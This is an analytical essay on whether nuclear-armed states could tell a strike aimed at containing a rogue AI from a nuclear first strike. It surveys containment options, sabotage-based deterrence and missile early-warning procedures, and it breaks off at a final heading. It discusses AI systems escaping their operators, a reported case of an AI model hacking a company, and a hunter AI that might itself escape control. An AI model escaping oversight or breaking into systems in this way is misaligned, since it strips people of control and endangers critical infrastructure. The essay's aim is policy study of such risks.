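# Could another state tell an AI-containment strike from a first strike?

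## What a containment strike and a first strike are, and why they could be confused

A containment strike is drastic action by a state, anywhere from sabotage to nuclear use, to stop an out-of-control AI system rather than to defeat another state. No government has ever carried one out. It matters to nuclear strategy because parts of it could look like the start of a nuclear war, and rivals with nuclear weapons would have minutes or hours to decide what they were seeing.

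Suppose a nuclear-armed state sees explosions at several large data centres inside a rival's borders, and power fails across the surrounding region. Some minutes later, the rival's government sends a message saying that an AI system had escaped its operators and was running in those buildings, and that the explosions were an attempt to stop it. The officials who read the message have to explain an odd event in another country. If the data centres were in their own country, the same message would come from a foreign power that had just bombed their territory. They could not quickly check its explanation, and the foreign power would have every motive to give the same one if the bombs were the start of a larger attack.

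The state that strikes is the acting state, and the nuclear-armed rival that has to interpret the strike is the observing state. The observing state fears a first strike, an opening attack that aims to destroy enough of its nuclear forces or command system that it cannot retaliate effectively. A study by the American research institute RAND defines the term more simply, as a large-scale nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland. That definition covers what lands and where, which sensors can more or less confirm. But a government deciding whether to fire back mostly wants to know the attack's purpose, which no sensor measures. Purpose also separates a containment strike from a first strike, and a single explosion could serve either one.

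### Loss of control, and the lack of a precedent

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. A rogue AI is the system responsible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) adopts the stricter definition and distinguishes loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases authorities can order an owner to act.

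These differences would matter a good deal to an observing state. "We have lost control of an AI" could refer to a model that copied itself onto a few servers, or to one that is breaking into hospitals and utilities faster than anyone can repair them. Somani and colleagues found that governments have no shared framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold at which one should trigger an emergency response. So even if the acting state is honest, it and its rivals have no agreed standard for judging its claim.

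The closest things to a precedent for a containment strike are not very close, because they involve government orders to companies rather than physical attacks. In June 2026, a US order on national security grounds led the AI company Anthropic to cut access to some of its models. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, wrote that Washington had switched off a model in three days. In July, after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, members of both parties in Congress backed a bill that would require the top AI firms to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use, according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.

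The remaining evidence comes from analogy (false alarms, past sabotage), theory, and exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one exercise, in which players formed a simulated US National Security Council committee and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Because the players took the part of American officials, the runs are probably better evidence of what an acting state would choose than of how a rival would interpret that choice.

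### Why a nuclear-armed state fears the opening blow

Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back from attacking because it expects ruinous retaliation. The weapons a country owns in peacetime therefore matter less than the ones it could still use after an attack, a point many commentators missed in the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He argued that even if the bombers were spread over ten bases, each in an extremely strong shelter, a given bomber would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack on it. Deterrence therefore requires the ability to strike second. *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions*, a standard glossary from the University of Illinois, includes this requirement in its definition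 of "assured destruction", which means having secure forces that can destroy much of an adversary's industry and population even after absorbing a first strike.

Besides survival, Wohlstetter's list of six hurdles includes making the decision to retaliate and communicating it. A country can keep every missile intact and still lose its deterrent if its leaders are dead or cannot reach the crews. Strategists call the people, sensors, computers and links that do this work nuclear command and control. This is the part of a nuclear arsenal that most resembles the target of a containment strike, because both consist largely of computers, power supplies and communication lines. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, published Russian policy provides for possible nuclear use in response to an attack on the infrastructure that controls nuclear weapons, and many experts think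 this could include cyberattacks. A containment strike that hit no missiles might therefore still meet a declared condition for a nuclear response.

A state that fears losing its force on the ground can adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the attack lands. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) traces the practice to the Cold War, when each superpower worried that thousands of incoming weapons would destroy its bombers, missiles and command system, and so kept part of its force ready to launch within minutes. Americans still disagree about what the option is for. *Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, gives its notional purpose as saving silo missiles from destruction and argues that the posture makes a crisis less stable. A reply in the same outlet, *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, argues that it is an option and not a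 doctrine, and that it exists mainly to deter.

Some vagueness about how a state would respond to an attack helps deterrence. Under a Reagan-era directive, one of the declassified papers described by the National Security Archive (2019), the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but "must leave Soviet planners with strong uncertainty" about its response. That may be sound policy against a deliberate attacker, but it makes it hard for a state planning a containment strike to predict whether its rival would hold its fire, because the rival may have spent decades making sure that nobody can predict its response.

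China seems to be moving in the same direction. According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, against roughly 3,700 American and 4,300 Russian warheads. The report also said China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles to support an "early warning counterstrike", a capability that the Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* likens to launch on warning. China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, with no exceptions, but a counterstrike launched on a false warning would be first use.

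### Recognition, time and tolerance

Discussions of whether a rival would "misread" a containment strike tend to conflate three questions. The first is recognition, or whether the observing state can tell what the strike was for. The second is time, or whether it can tell before it feels obliged to decide how to respond. The third is tolerance, or whether it would hold back even if it knew the strike's purpose.

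A state that is struck would have to consider a third possibility besides a containment strike and a first strike, which is an attack meant to hold back its AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another from racing to dominant AI by threatening to sabotage, or "maim", each other's projects, and it calls for making that readiness common knowledge so that nobody misreads a maiming act. From outside, such an attack could look identical to a strike on an AI that nobody controls, and a Chinese official could easily suspect sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. That is a reasonable recommendation for a planner,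 but it also gives Beijing a published reason to doubt any later claim that a strike was aimed at a runaway system.

Better sensors can't settle the matter on their own either. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling noted that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, reducing the chance of one mistake raises the chance of the other. If an observing state trains its officers to accept "it was only an AI" as an explanation, it also makes it easier for an attacker to use that explanation falsely.

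A long-range missile takes less than thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, as Jeffrey Lewis points out, and an investigation can't help a government that has to decide before it finishes. But how much time a government has depends partly on its own forces. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, and that governments decide hastily when they believe striking an hour sooner would bring an enormous advantage. A country whose weapons can survive an attack can wait for better evidence.

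The argument fits into a line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, in the observing state's judgement, that a first strike is under way. Let *M* be the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *L* the extra harm of having waited when the strike was real, which is to say the loss of whatever prompt firing would have saved. Waiting is the better choice as long as *p* × *L* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *M*, or in other words as long as *p* stays below *M* / (*M* + *L*). If *M* is four times *L*, the state should hold its fire unless it is more than 80% sure. Put more of its weapons on submarines, so that *L* falls to a tenth of what it was, and the threshold rises to about 98%. (These numbers are only illustrations, and leaders in a bunker will not be doing this sum.)

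The least reliable part of the calculation is *p*, because the observing state's estimate depends on what it thinks the other side fears. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could be led to attack because each raises its estimate on the grounds that the other might be doing the same. An acting state that has just struck a data centre may put its own nuclear forces on alert in case the rival misunderstands the strike, and the rival would then have to interpret the alert as well.

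Tolerance gets the least attention of the three, perhaps because misreading seems like the whole problem. Even if the observing state believes the message, the strike may have killed its citizens and destroyed its most valuable computers, and a government that lets this pass invites more of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* raises a similar doubt about deterrence by sabotage, because destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present US-China relations and past sabotage has typically happened during wars. A state that believes the message need not respond with nuclear weapons. But if the strike has damaged its early-warning or command links, it is exposed whatever the acting state intended.

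Conversely, a government that cannot tell what kind of strike it is seeing may still not retaliate, because its submarines are safe. Correct recognition is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent retaliation, and a state that puts all its effort into explaining its strike may be working on the wrong part of the problem.

### Where the target lies

An observing state can easily tolerate a containment strike on the acting state's own soil, since it has lost nothing. It should also find the strike easier to recognise, because countries do not usually start a nuclear war by destroying their own computers. However, Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not lawfully cut a rogue AI's electricity quickly. Grid disconnection is the last of six steps on their ladder of responses, and a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts. Even then,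 a data centre might keep running, as some did on on-site backup power in two recent events after losing their grid connection. A rival that saw weeks of litigation before a blackout would have plenty of context for it. But they acknowledge that a government might override the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, and the blackout or explosion would then come with no visible lead-up.

When the target is on the observing state's own soil, the strike is by any ordinary standard an attack on that state's territory, and the acting state could have asked it to switch the machines off instead. If the acting state did not ask, its claim that the strike was meant to contain an AI is less credible. If it asked and was refused, that state's engineers presumably thought the system was under control, so the two governments disagree about the fact that would justify the strike. The location of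 data centres could make confusion more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building them in remote places, as the superpowers did with their missile silos. This would spare civilians, but if the same empty regions end up hosting both, a missile heading for a data centre may look for most of its flight like one heading for a silo.

If the data centre is in a third country, it may be unclear which state is the observing state. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, an American company. This was an act of war, not of containment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) uses the attack to open a discussion of American plans for advanced AI facilities in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Iranian state media justified the Bahrain attack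 by saying that the site supported US military and intelligence operations. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. A state that hit such a building to stop a rogue AI would also hit banks, delivery apps and perhaps US military systems, and Washington would have to decide which of these was the intended target. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centres far from any fighting can widen a conflict.

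The last possibility is that the AI has spread so far that the target is everywhere. Every other nuclear-armed state would then be both an observer and a victim. Vermeer, whose study considers nuclear explosions in space among other desperate measures, concludes that without multilateral communication and credible signals of intent, such an act "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and that even partner nations might respond in kind. The number of observers alone makes this case harder than the others. If each of the other eight nuclear-armed states independently had a 95% chance of holding its fire, the chance that all eight would do so would be about 66%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a single launch would change every other state's position.

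## What each containment option looks like from outside

A government that had lost control of an AI system would probably first switch off whatever it could itself, and go further only if that failed. Its options range from a blackout at home, through sabotage and self-spreading programs, to a worldwide internet shutdown, an air strike on a data centre and nuclear explosions in space. Another state would notice some of these within seconds and might never notice others.

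Much of the public analysis of drastic containment options comes from Vermeer, writing for RAND. He looked for technical measures with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He examined high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground; a shutdown of the global internet; and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI. He left out cutting power to data centres because it is too local, and bombing power stations or computing sites because he thought it would be hard to do globally.

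His paper assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world or is likely to, and that somebody has already established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. That is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question, but it leaves out how the risk was established, which a rival would find hardest to accept. Beijing or Moscow would see the same measures without having established that any such risk existed.

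### Switching things off at home

Cutting the power or network connections of a data centre on a state's own soil threatens nobody else. Outsiders would notice quickly, because foreign customers would see servers stop responding within minutes and satellites can photograph a dark region at night. But they couldn't see the reason. An outage at a single data centre would look like a fault, and a regional blackout would look like a grid failure or somebody else's cyberattack.

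Larger containment measures look more threatening from outside. Vermeer writes that the US government might be able to isolate the country from the rest of the world if it could compel the largest American network companies to cooperate. The officials ordering this would consider it a quarantine, but a rival's analysts might see preparation for an attack, since a state that expected a wave of cyberattacks within hours would also want to isolate itself.

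On the other hand, a state that is about to fight would normally want its best computers running. Power and connections can also come back within hours or days of a blackout, so a rival loses little by waiting to see whether they do. Vermeer thinks such measures would probably be better than HEMP where officials can identify specific targets, with less collateral damage and less risk of massive retaliation.

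### Sabotage abroad

If the AI is running in another country that can't or won't switch it off, the acting state might try to covertly sabotage something there. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists ways China might attack American AI development, in ascending order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, sabotage that nobody admits to, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes and HEMP. He drew up the list for a contest between rivals, but the options for containing a rogue AI would be much the same, apart from the assassinations.

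An observing state would recognise covert sabotage more slowly than any other option on that list. Transformers and cables often fail for innocent reasons, and a spoiled training run can look like an engineering mistake. Finding out who or what caused an incident, and whether anyone intended it, might take weeks or months. After a loss of control, the rogue AI would also be a suspect, because it might have damaged the site itself or planted evidence that a foreign state did.

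This obscurity helps the acting state at first, since nobody retaliates for an apparent accident. But the acting state must then either admit that it attacked another country or stay silent and hope nobody finds out. If it stays silent and investigators later discover the intrusion, they will have no explanation for it, and they will naturally guess that a secret attack on a country's best computers was meant to cripple a competitor.

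Delaney points out that cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between rivals, while physical strikes on an adversary's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. But the damage from a cyberattack may be hard to undo. He suggests that China might be able to plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely say that it had, and that the United States might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive work. A state that only wanted to stop a rogue AI would face the same suspicion, because it could withdraw afterwards and still have no way of proving that it had left nothing behind.

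### A program that hunts the rogue AI

Vermeer's study describes two kinds of AI tools. One, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other, hunter/killer AI, would spread through the systems where the rogue AI was running and remove it. Both would have to be very good at breaking into computers, since a rogue AI that had spread would be on machines that belong to other people, presumably including other governments.

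From outside, either one looks like a very capable computer worm. Defenders would probably notice something within hours, or sooner if the program crowded out their own work, but they would have trouble identifying it. If they were already fighting the rogue AI, they would have to work out which of the two self-spreading programs was the attacker and whether the same country had sent both. They would also have many other suspects, because governments and criminal groups have strong reasons to build autonomous hacking systems and some are already experimenting with them. If the program got into networks that also carry nuclear orders, the rival could take this for an attempt to blind it before a strike.

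Vermeer describes a built-in kill switch for the digital vermin as ideal but arguably optional, because stopping the rogue AI by any means might matter more than recovering after the crisis, and the rogue AI might find the switch and exploit it. That reasoning makes sense for the acting state, but the rival would have foreign software loose in its systems that the sender may be unable to stop.

The hunter must be capable enough to beat an opponent that adapts, yet stay under human control, and Vermeer thinks it possible that no program can do both. He also thinks the hunter could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI scavenged for machines, which might make up for the restraints on the hunter. He considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than his other two options, though highly speculative. If the hunter also escaped control, the acting state would have to explain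 to its rivals why it had deliberately released a program that became a second rogue AI.

### Shutting down the internet

The internet can't be switched off from any single place. It has spare routes nearly everywhere, and the organisations that run its central systems are scattered across many countries. Vermeer counts more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and satellites and large companies' private links add to these. He judges that nobody could physically disconnect it all quickly enough to be useful. Interfering with the systems that direct traffic might be feasible, at least for a while, but it would require simultaneous control over many organisations, and a clever AI might find routes that people don't use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to get rid of it, without the internet to help them organise.

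Every government would notice an attempt to shut down the internet. Vermeer expects that monitoring systems would detect the larger disruptions and probably trigger automatic repairs, so the first visible sign might be a network repeatedly failing and recovering. Other effects would take about a day to appear. Many engineers would at first suspect a mistake, because a provider's error started a major outage in 2020. A rival's military would also consider whether someone was cutting communications at the start of a war. Several undersea cables failing together would be stronger evidence of that, since a configuration error can't cut a cable. Engineers can reverse a software change quickly, but repairing a cut cable requires a ship and often takes weeks.

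The shutdown would also cut off much of the information a rival would normally use to work out what was happening, such as foreign news, messages from its embassies and emails between engineers. The rival's military links might still work, but it would be less certain about what was happening just when the acting state most needed to explain itself.

However, the version of this option most likely to succeed is also the least likely to confuse other states. Vermeer thinks a more robust shutdown would need near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Governments that had agreed to take part would already know what the blackout was for. The danger lies in a unilateral attempt, which he expects to work badly.

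### Bombing a data centre

States have already bombed data centres, though none of the attacks involved a rogue AI. When Iran struck three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, the United States and Israel had been at war with it for one day. Brookings describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fire-suppression systems set off by the attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. The same month, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the Gulf sites as still offline.

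The March attack was clearly an act of war because it came during one, but its exact purpose was less clear. Iran claimed that military and intelligence work was done at the Bahrain site. Brookings argues more broadly that adversaries may attack data centres to disrupt economies, signal political intent or harm rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations article treats the attack mainly as a warning about how exposed AI's buildings are. These readings are compatible, but the analysts had months to think and did not have to decide whether to launch missiles.

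Accounts conflicted over whether a second attack reached its target. On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps announced that it had hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. According to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026), Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, Amazon had not confirmed any damage, and its status pages showed no change in service. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the Guard Corps gave a new reason for this attack, which was retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Within five months, Iran had given two different reasons for targeting the same company in the same country.

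Russia is a closer comparison because it has nuclear weapons. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the country's dominant internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. The buildings also held Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American chips that Russia can't easily replace, so the raid probably set back Russian AI. A few days later Ukraine hit another data centre, which Russia's largest bank was building.

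Moscow evidently did not take these raids for the start of a nuclear attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its drones could not have been the first wave of a nuclear strike, and the two countries had been bombing each other for more than four years. An American missile heading for a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese one heading for Virginia, would come from a nuclear-armed state that had not already been bombing the other country.

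The choice of weapon would matter too. Slow drones might give a rival an hour or more of radar tracks to study, if its radars picked them up at all. Early-warning satellites can detect a large missile soon after launch but can't identify what kind of warhead it carries, and states have so far armed intercontinental-range missiles almost entirely with nuclear warheads. The Council on Foreign Relations article stresses that data centres are large, fixed, expensive and slow to build, so the damage would last whatever weapon was used, even if the attacker apologised.

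A containment strike could also be blamed on the wrong state. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. If another state struck a Gulf data centre to stop a rogue AI, Iran would be the first suspect, and the United States might retaliate against Iran before anyone explained the strike.

### Nuclear explosions in space

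HEMP is the extreme case, and Vermeer's arithmetic gives a sense of its size. He estimates that one explosion would expose roughly 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Covering the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 weapons. He calls the global figure of 150 an extreme notional example, and it would fall considerably if a weaker pulse were enough or if the targets were only one nation's data centres. But 150 weapons is about a quarter of China's stockpile. It is also more than one for each of the hundred or so Chinese silos that probably hold missiles, so a salvo of that size would be large enough to be the attack Chinese planners fear most.

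Vermeer argues that HEMP would be a viable option only if four things were true:

1. The pulse would damage enough of the electronics that matter. Ordinary buildings weaken it, large computing facilities may weaken it more than most, and nobody can know the real effect without setting one off.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover faster than people who had just wrecked their own power grid.
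4. Adversaries would be unlikely to answer with their own nuclear arsenals.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the effect had to be global. The first three concern physics, stockpiles and the AI. The fourth depends on what other governments believe, and he warns that they would see a preemptive nuclear strike. That seems right. A rival would see dozens of missile launches at once, well before it could know where the weapons would explode. It would then see nuclear explosions one after another, since Vermeer says they would have to be spaced out in time. Then its power and communications would begin to fail, as they would in the opening phase of a first strike.

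Vermeer also considers combining his options. In his example, AI tools would attack the rogue AI directly, an internet shutdown would then limit its ability to spread, and HEMP would be the last resort. This order makes sense for defeating an AI because the least destructive measure comes first. But a rival would see foreign software spread through its computers, then its communications fail, and then missiles launch, and a government planning a surprise nuclear attack might well choose the same order.

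He concludes that all three options are unlikely to be reliable, because each depends on conditions that would be hard to meet even if the threat were clear and the authorities accepted severe collateral damage. He therefore argues for preventing such an AI from ever appearing, doing more research, and planning with other countries before a crisis. Advance planning could replace a single global action with many local and national measures. These would look much less like a nuclear attack, though that is not his main reason for recommending such planning.

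### The same building, for two reasons

Besides mistaking containment for war, a rival could mistake it for an attack on a competitor, of the kind that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes as a deterrent. In that March 2025 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would begin with cyberattacks and move on to bombs if those failed. The three argue that this is already the default situation and that governments should make it more stable.

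Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. Second, given that belief, China attacks American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each conditional on the ones before, so the chance that all three hold is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but the first two alone imply about a 42% chance of a serious Chinese attack on American AI motivated by rivalry.

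Several objections concern whether sabotage would happen or work. China may fear escalation, especially from strikes on American soil, and nuclear-armed states have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. It may also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, in which case it has no need to attack, although its shortage of computing power may keep it from catching up. The United States might continue AI development in hardened underground sites or spread its training over many places. The reply is that today's computing is concentrated and fairly easy to destroy, and that moving it would take time and money. Hawks in Washington might also refuse to back down, though the public would presumably prefer a deal to a nuclear war.

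For an observing state, the most important objection to MAIM is that it has no clear red line. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event, AI progress comes in small steps, so a leading state could keep adding computing power without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney records two replies. The first is that ambiguity can also deter. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is still more careful than it would otherwise be. The second is that a saboteur can show where its limits are by starting with cyberattacks and escalating gradually while there is time to negotiate.

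The second reply defends MAIM well but raises a serious problem for containment. If rivals learn to treat small acts of sabotage as messages about the AI race, they would read such an act as a demand to slow down, and perhaps as a threat of worse to come, even when it was meant to stop a rogue AI.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some theoretical grounds for expecting this kind of suspicion. It first models the US-China race as a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if neither did. In this model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Both sides act against each other in the equilibrium of any one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result depends on the assumption that the race is one.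 The paper goes on to models with repeated play, AI-derived "wonder weapons" and possible pre-emptive strikes. Still, an official who had absorbed the basic model would start by expecting competitors to sabotage each other.

American planners have started to discuss the reverse case, in which China is ahead of the United States. *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study, recommends an exercise on stopping China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes more of the reasoning of the study's author, Jacob Stokes. Stokes contends that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline of Wilkins's article goes further than the study, which recommends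 testing an option in an exercise rather than using it, but a Chinese analyst trying to explain a fire at a data centre might remember the headline better than the recommendation.

The rest of the study is more cautious. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically give either country dominance, and says that AGI is the guiding goal in Silicon Valley but not yet in China's AI community. It urges Washington to set up diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing, and notes that the two countries' leaders discussed the subject in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. But it tells Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China develops it first. American agents inside a Chinese AI laboratory could therefore be there to copy the system, to cripple it or to stop it from escaping, and guards who caught them would be unlikely to guess that they had come to prevent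 an escape.

CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable. A government that attacked to prevent it would then be acting on an estimate and could not point to an event that everyone had seen. The same would be true of a government that attacked a rogue AI in another country.

When a state says it is attacking to contain an AI, it may often be telling the truth but leaving out that it also wants an advantage over its rival. One of the reasons Delaney gives for China to fear American superintelligence is that the United States might fail to control it, in which case the AI could disempower both countries. A Chinese leader who ordered an attack on an American laboratory might sincerely want to stop a dangerous system and also want to stop America from winning, and the ministers who agreed might each have a different reason. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control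 among five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power, alongside new military capabilities. A loss of control in one country is thus both an emergency for everyone and an opportunity for its rival.

A rival can't tell from a destroyed building why it was attacked, though the surrounding facts may help a little. If a state bombs a rival's data centre and keeps its own largest AI projects running, the rival will conclude that containment wasn't the motive. Delaney expects that sabotaging rivals while racing to build AI would probably bring American escalation, and that a state frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But those limits would take weeks to agree on and longer to verify, and the rival has to form its first opinion much sooner.

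*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than race to AGI or restrict it. The strategy is modelled on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can absorb an attack on its data centres has less reason to react in a hurry, which would help in every case described here. But a computing system that can survive a foreign attack is also harder to stop from outside if the AI running on it is the problem, so a state trying to contain that AI might have to hit harder, and look more like an enemy, than it would today.

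### The options compared

The times below are rough estimates of how soon a rival would notice that something had happened, usually well before it could work out why.

| Option | What a rival would detect | How soon | Hostile act it resembles | Can the acting state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or networks at home | Dead servers, a dark region, perhaps a country leaving the internet | Minutes | Little, if small; preparation for war, if nationwide | Yes, in hours or days |
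| Covert sabotage abroad | Broken equipment or spoiled training runs, with no obvious culprit | Days to months, or never | An attempt to cripple a competitor | Partly; trust in the systems returns slowly |
| A program that hunts the rogue AI | Unknown software spreading through its networks | Hours, perhaps less | A major cyberattack, or blinding before a strike | Doubtful, especially without a kill switch |
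| Disrupting the global internet | Traffic failing in many countries at once | Minutes; about a day for some effects | Cutting communications at the start of a war | Software changes, yes; cut cables take weeks |
| Conventional strike on a data centre | Missiles or drones, then explosions | Minutes after a missile launch; perhaps only on impact for drones | The opening of a war, or a first strike if the missile could be nuclear | No |
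| HEMP | Many missile launches, nuclear explosions in space, failing electronics | Within minutes of launch | A nuclear first strike | No |

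## How a nuclear-armed state judges whether it is under attack

Nuclear-armed states expect that they may one day have to recognise an attack within minutes. The United States and Russia have spent decades building satellites, radars and procedures for that purpose, and China is catching up. The satellites and radars are designed to detect missiles on their way to a target. They would give some help to a government trying to interpret a containment strike, but mostly with questions other than whether it was a first strike.

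### From launch to decision

Far more is public about the American procedure than about other states' procedures. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows it through an imagined first strike during a crisis with Russia. The first evidence would come from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's exhaust as it climbs. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and after they stop, the missile is much harder for the satellites to track. Ground radars then track it as it coasts through space. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the shortest routes over the Arctic, and others on Cape Cod and in California watch for missiles fired from submarines. A radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, so it can confirm the satellites' warning only some minutes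 later.

Meanwhile, officers assess how far to trust the data, and a series of secure conference calls brings in more senior people. The early calls assess whether the warning is reliable. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, join a "missile attack conference" to work out how to respond. Each call follows a script so that nobody skips a step or misrecords a decision. Only the president can order a nuclear launch. A military aide who is always nearby carries the plans and communication equipment in a briefcase, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card.

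The president could fire before anything lands, wait for the first explosions, or absorb the whole attack and respond afterwards. He could also send up the bombers, which he can recall, whereas nobody can disable a long-range missile after launch. Sending them up would give him more time to think, but the other side would probably notice the bombers and have to guess why they were flying.

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only a few minutes for some missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. Raising the alarm uses up part of that. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon thinks that China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Suppose a state needs four minutes to raise the alarm and another five to send out an order and get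 its own missiles clear of their silos. (The five is a guess, for illustration.) A 30-minute flight then leaves

30 − 4 − 5 = 21 minutes

for radar confirmation, the conference calls and the decision. A 15-minute flight leaves six. If the acting state wants to explain itself, its message has to arrive, reach the right people and persuade them within the same few minutes.

The American system requires evidence from two independent kinds of sensor, a rule that specialists call dual phenomenology, because different instruments make different mistakes. Sunlight on high clouds can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but radar won't detect it. The rising Moon can return a radar echo, but it has no exhaust for an infrared sensor to pick up. If each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and did so independently, both would go wrong on the same day about once in a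 million days, or 2,700 years. Real systems are less reliable than this because a fault in the computers that combine the data can affect both. The United States has also closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so a missile from the south might appear on the satellites with no radar to confirm it.

The United States is now adding more satellites in several orbits, which makes the network harder to destroy but brings in data of uneven quality. Hays asks how officers should weigh reports from satellites that have not passed the strict certification for nuclear warning. Software can help combine the reports, but participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) worried that AI analysis might push leaders to decide sooner.

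### What the sensors leave out

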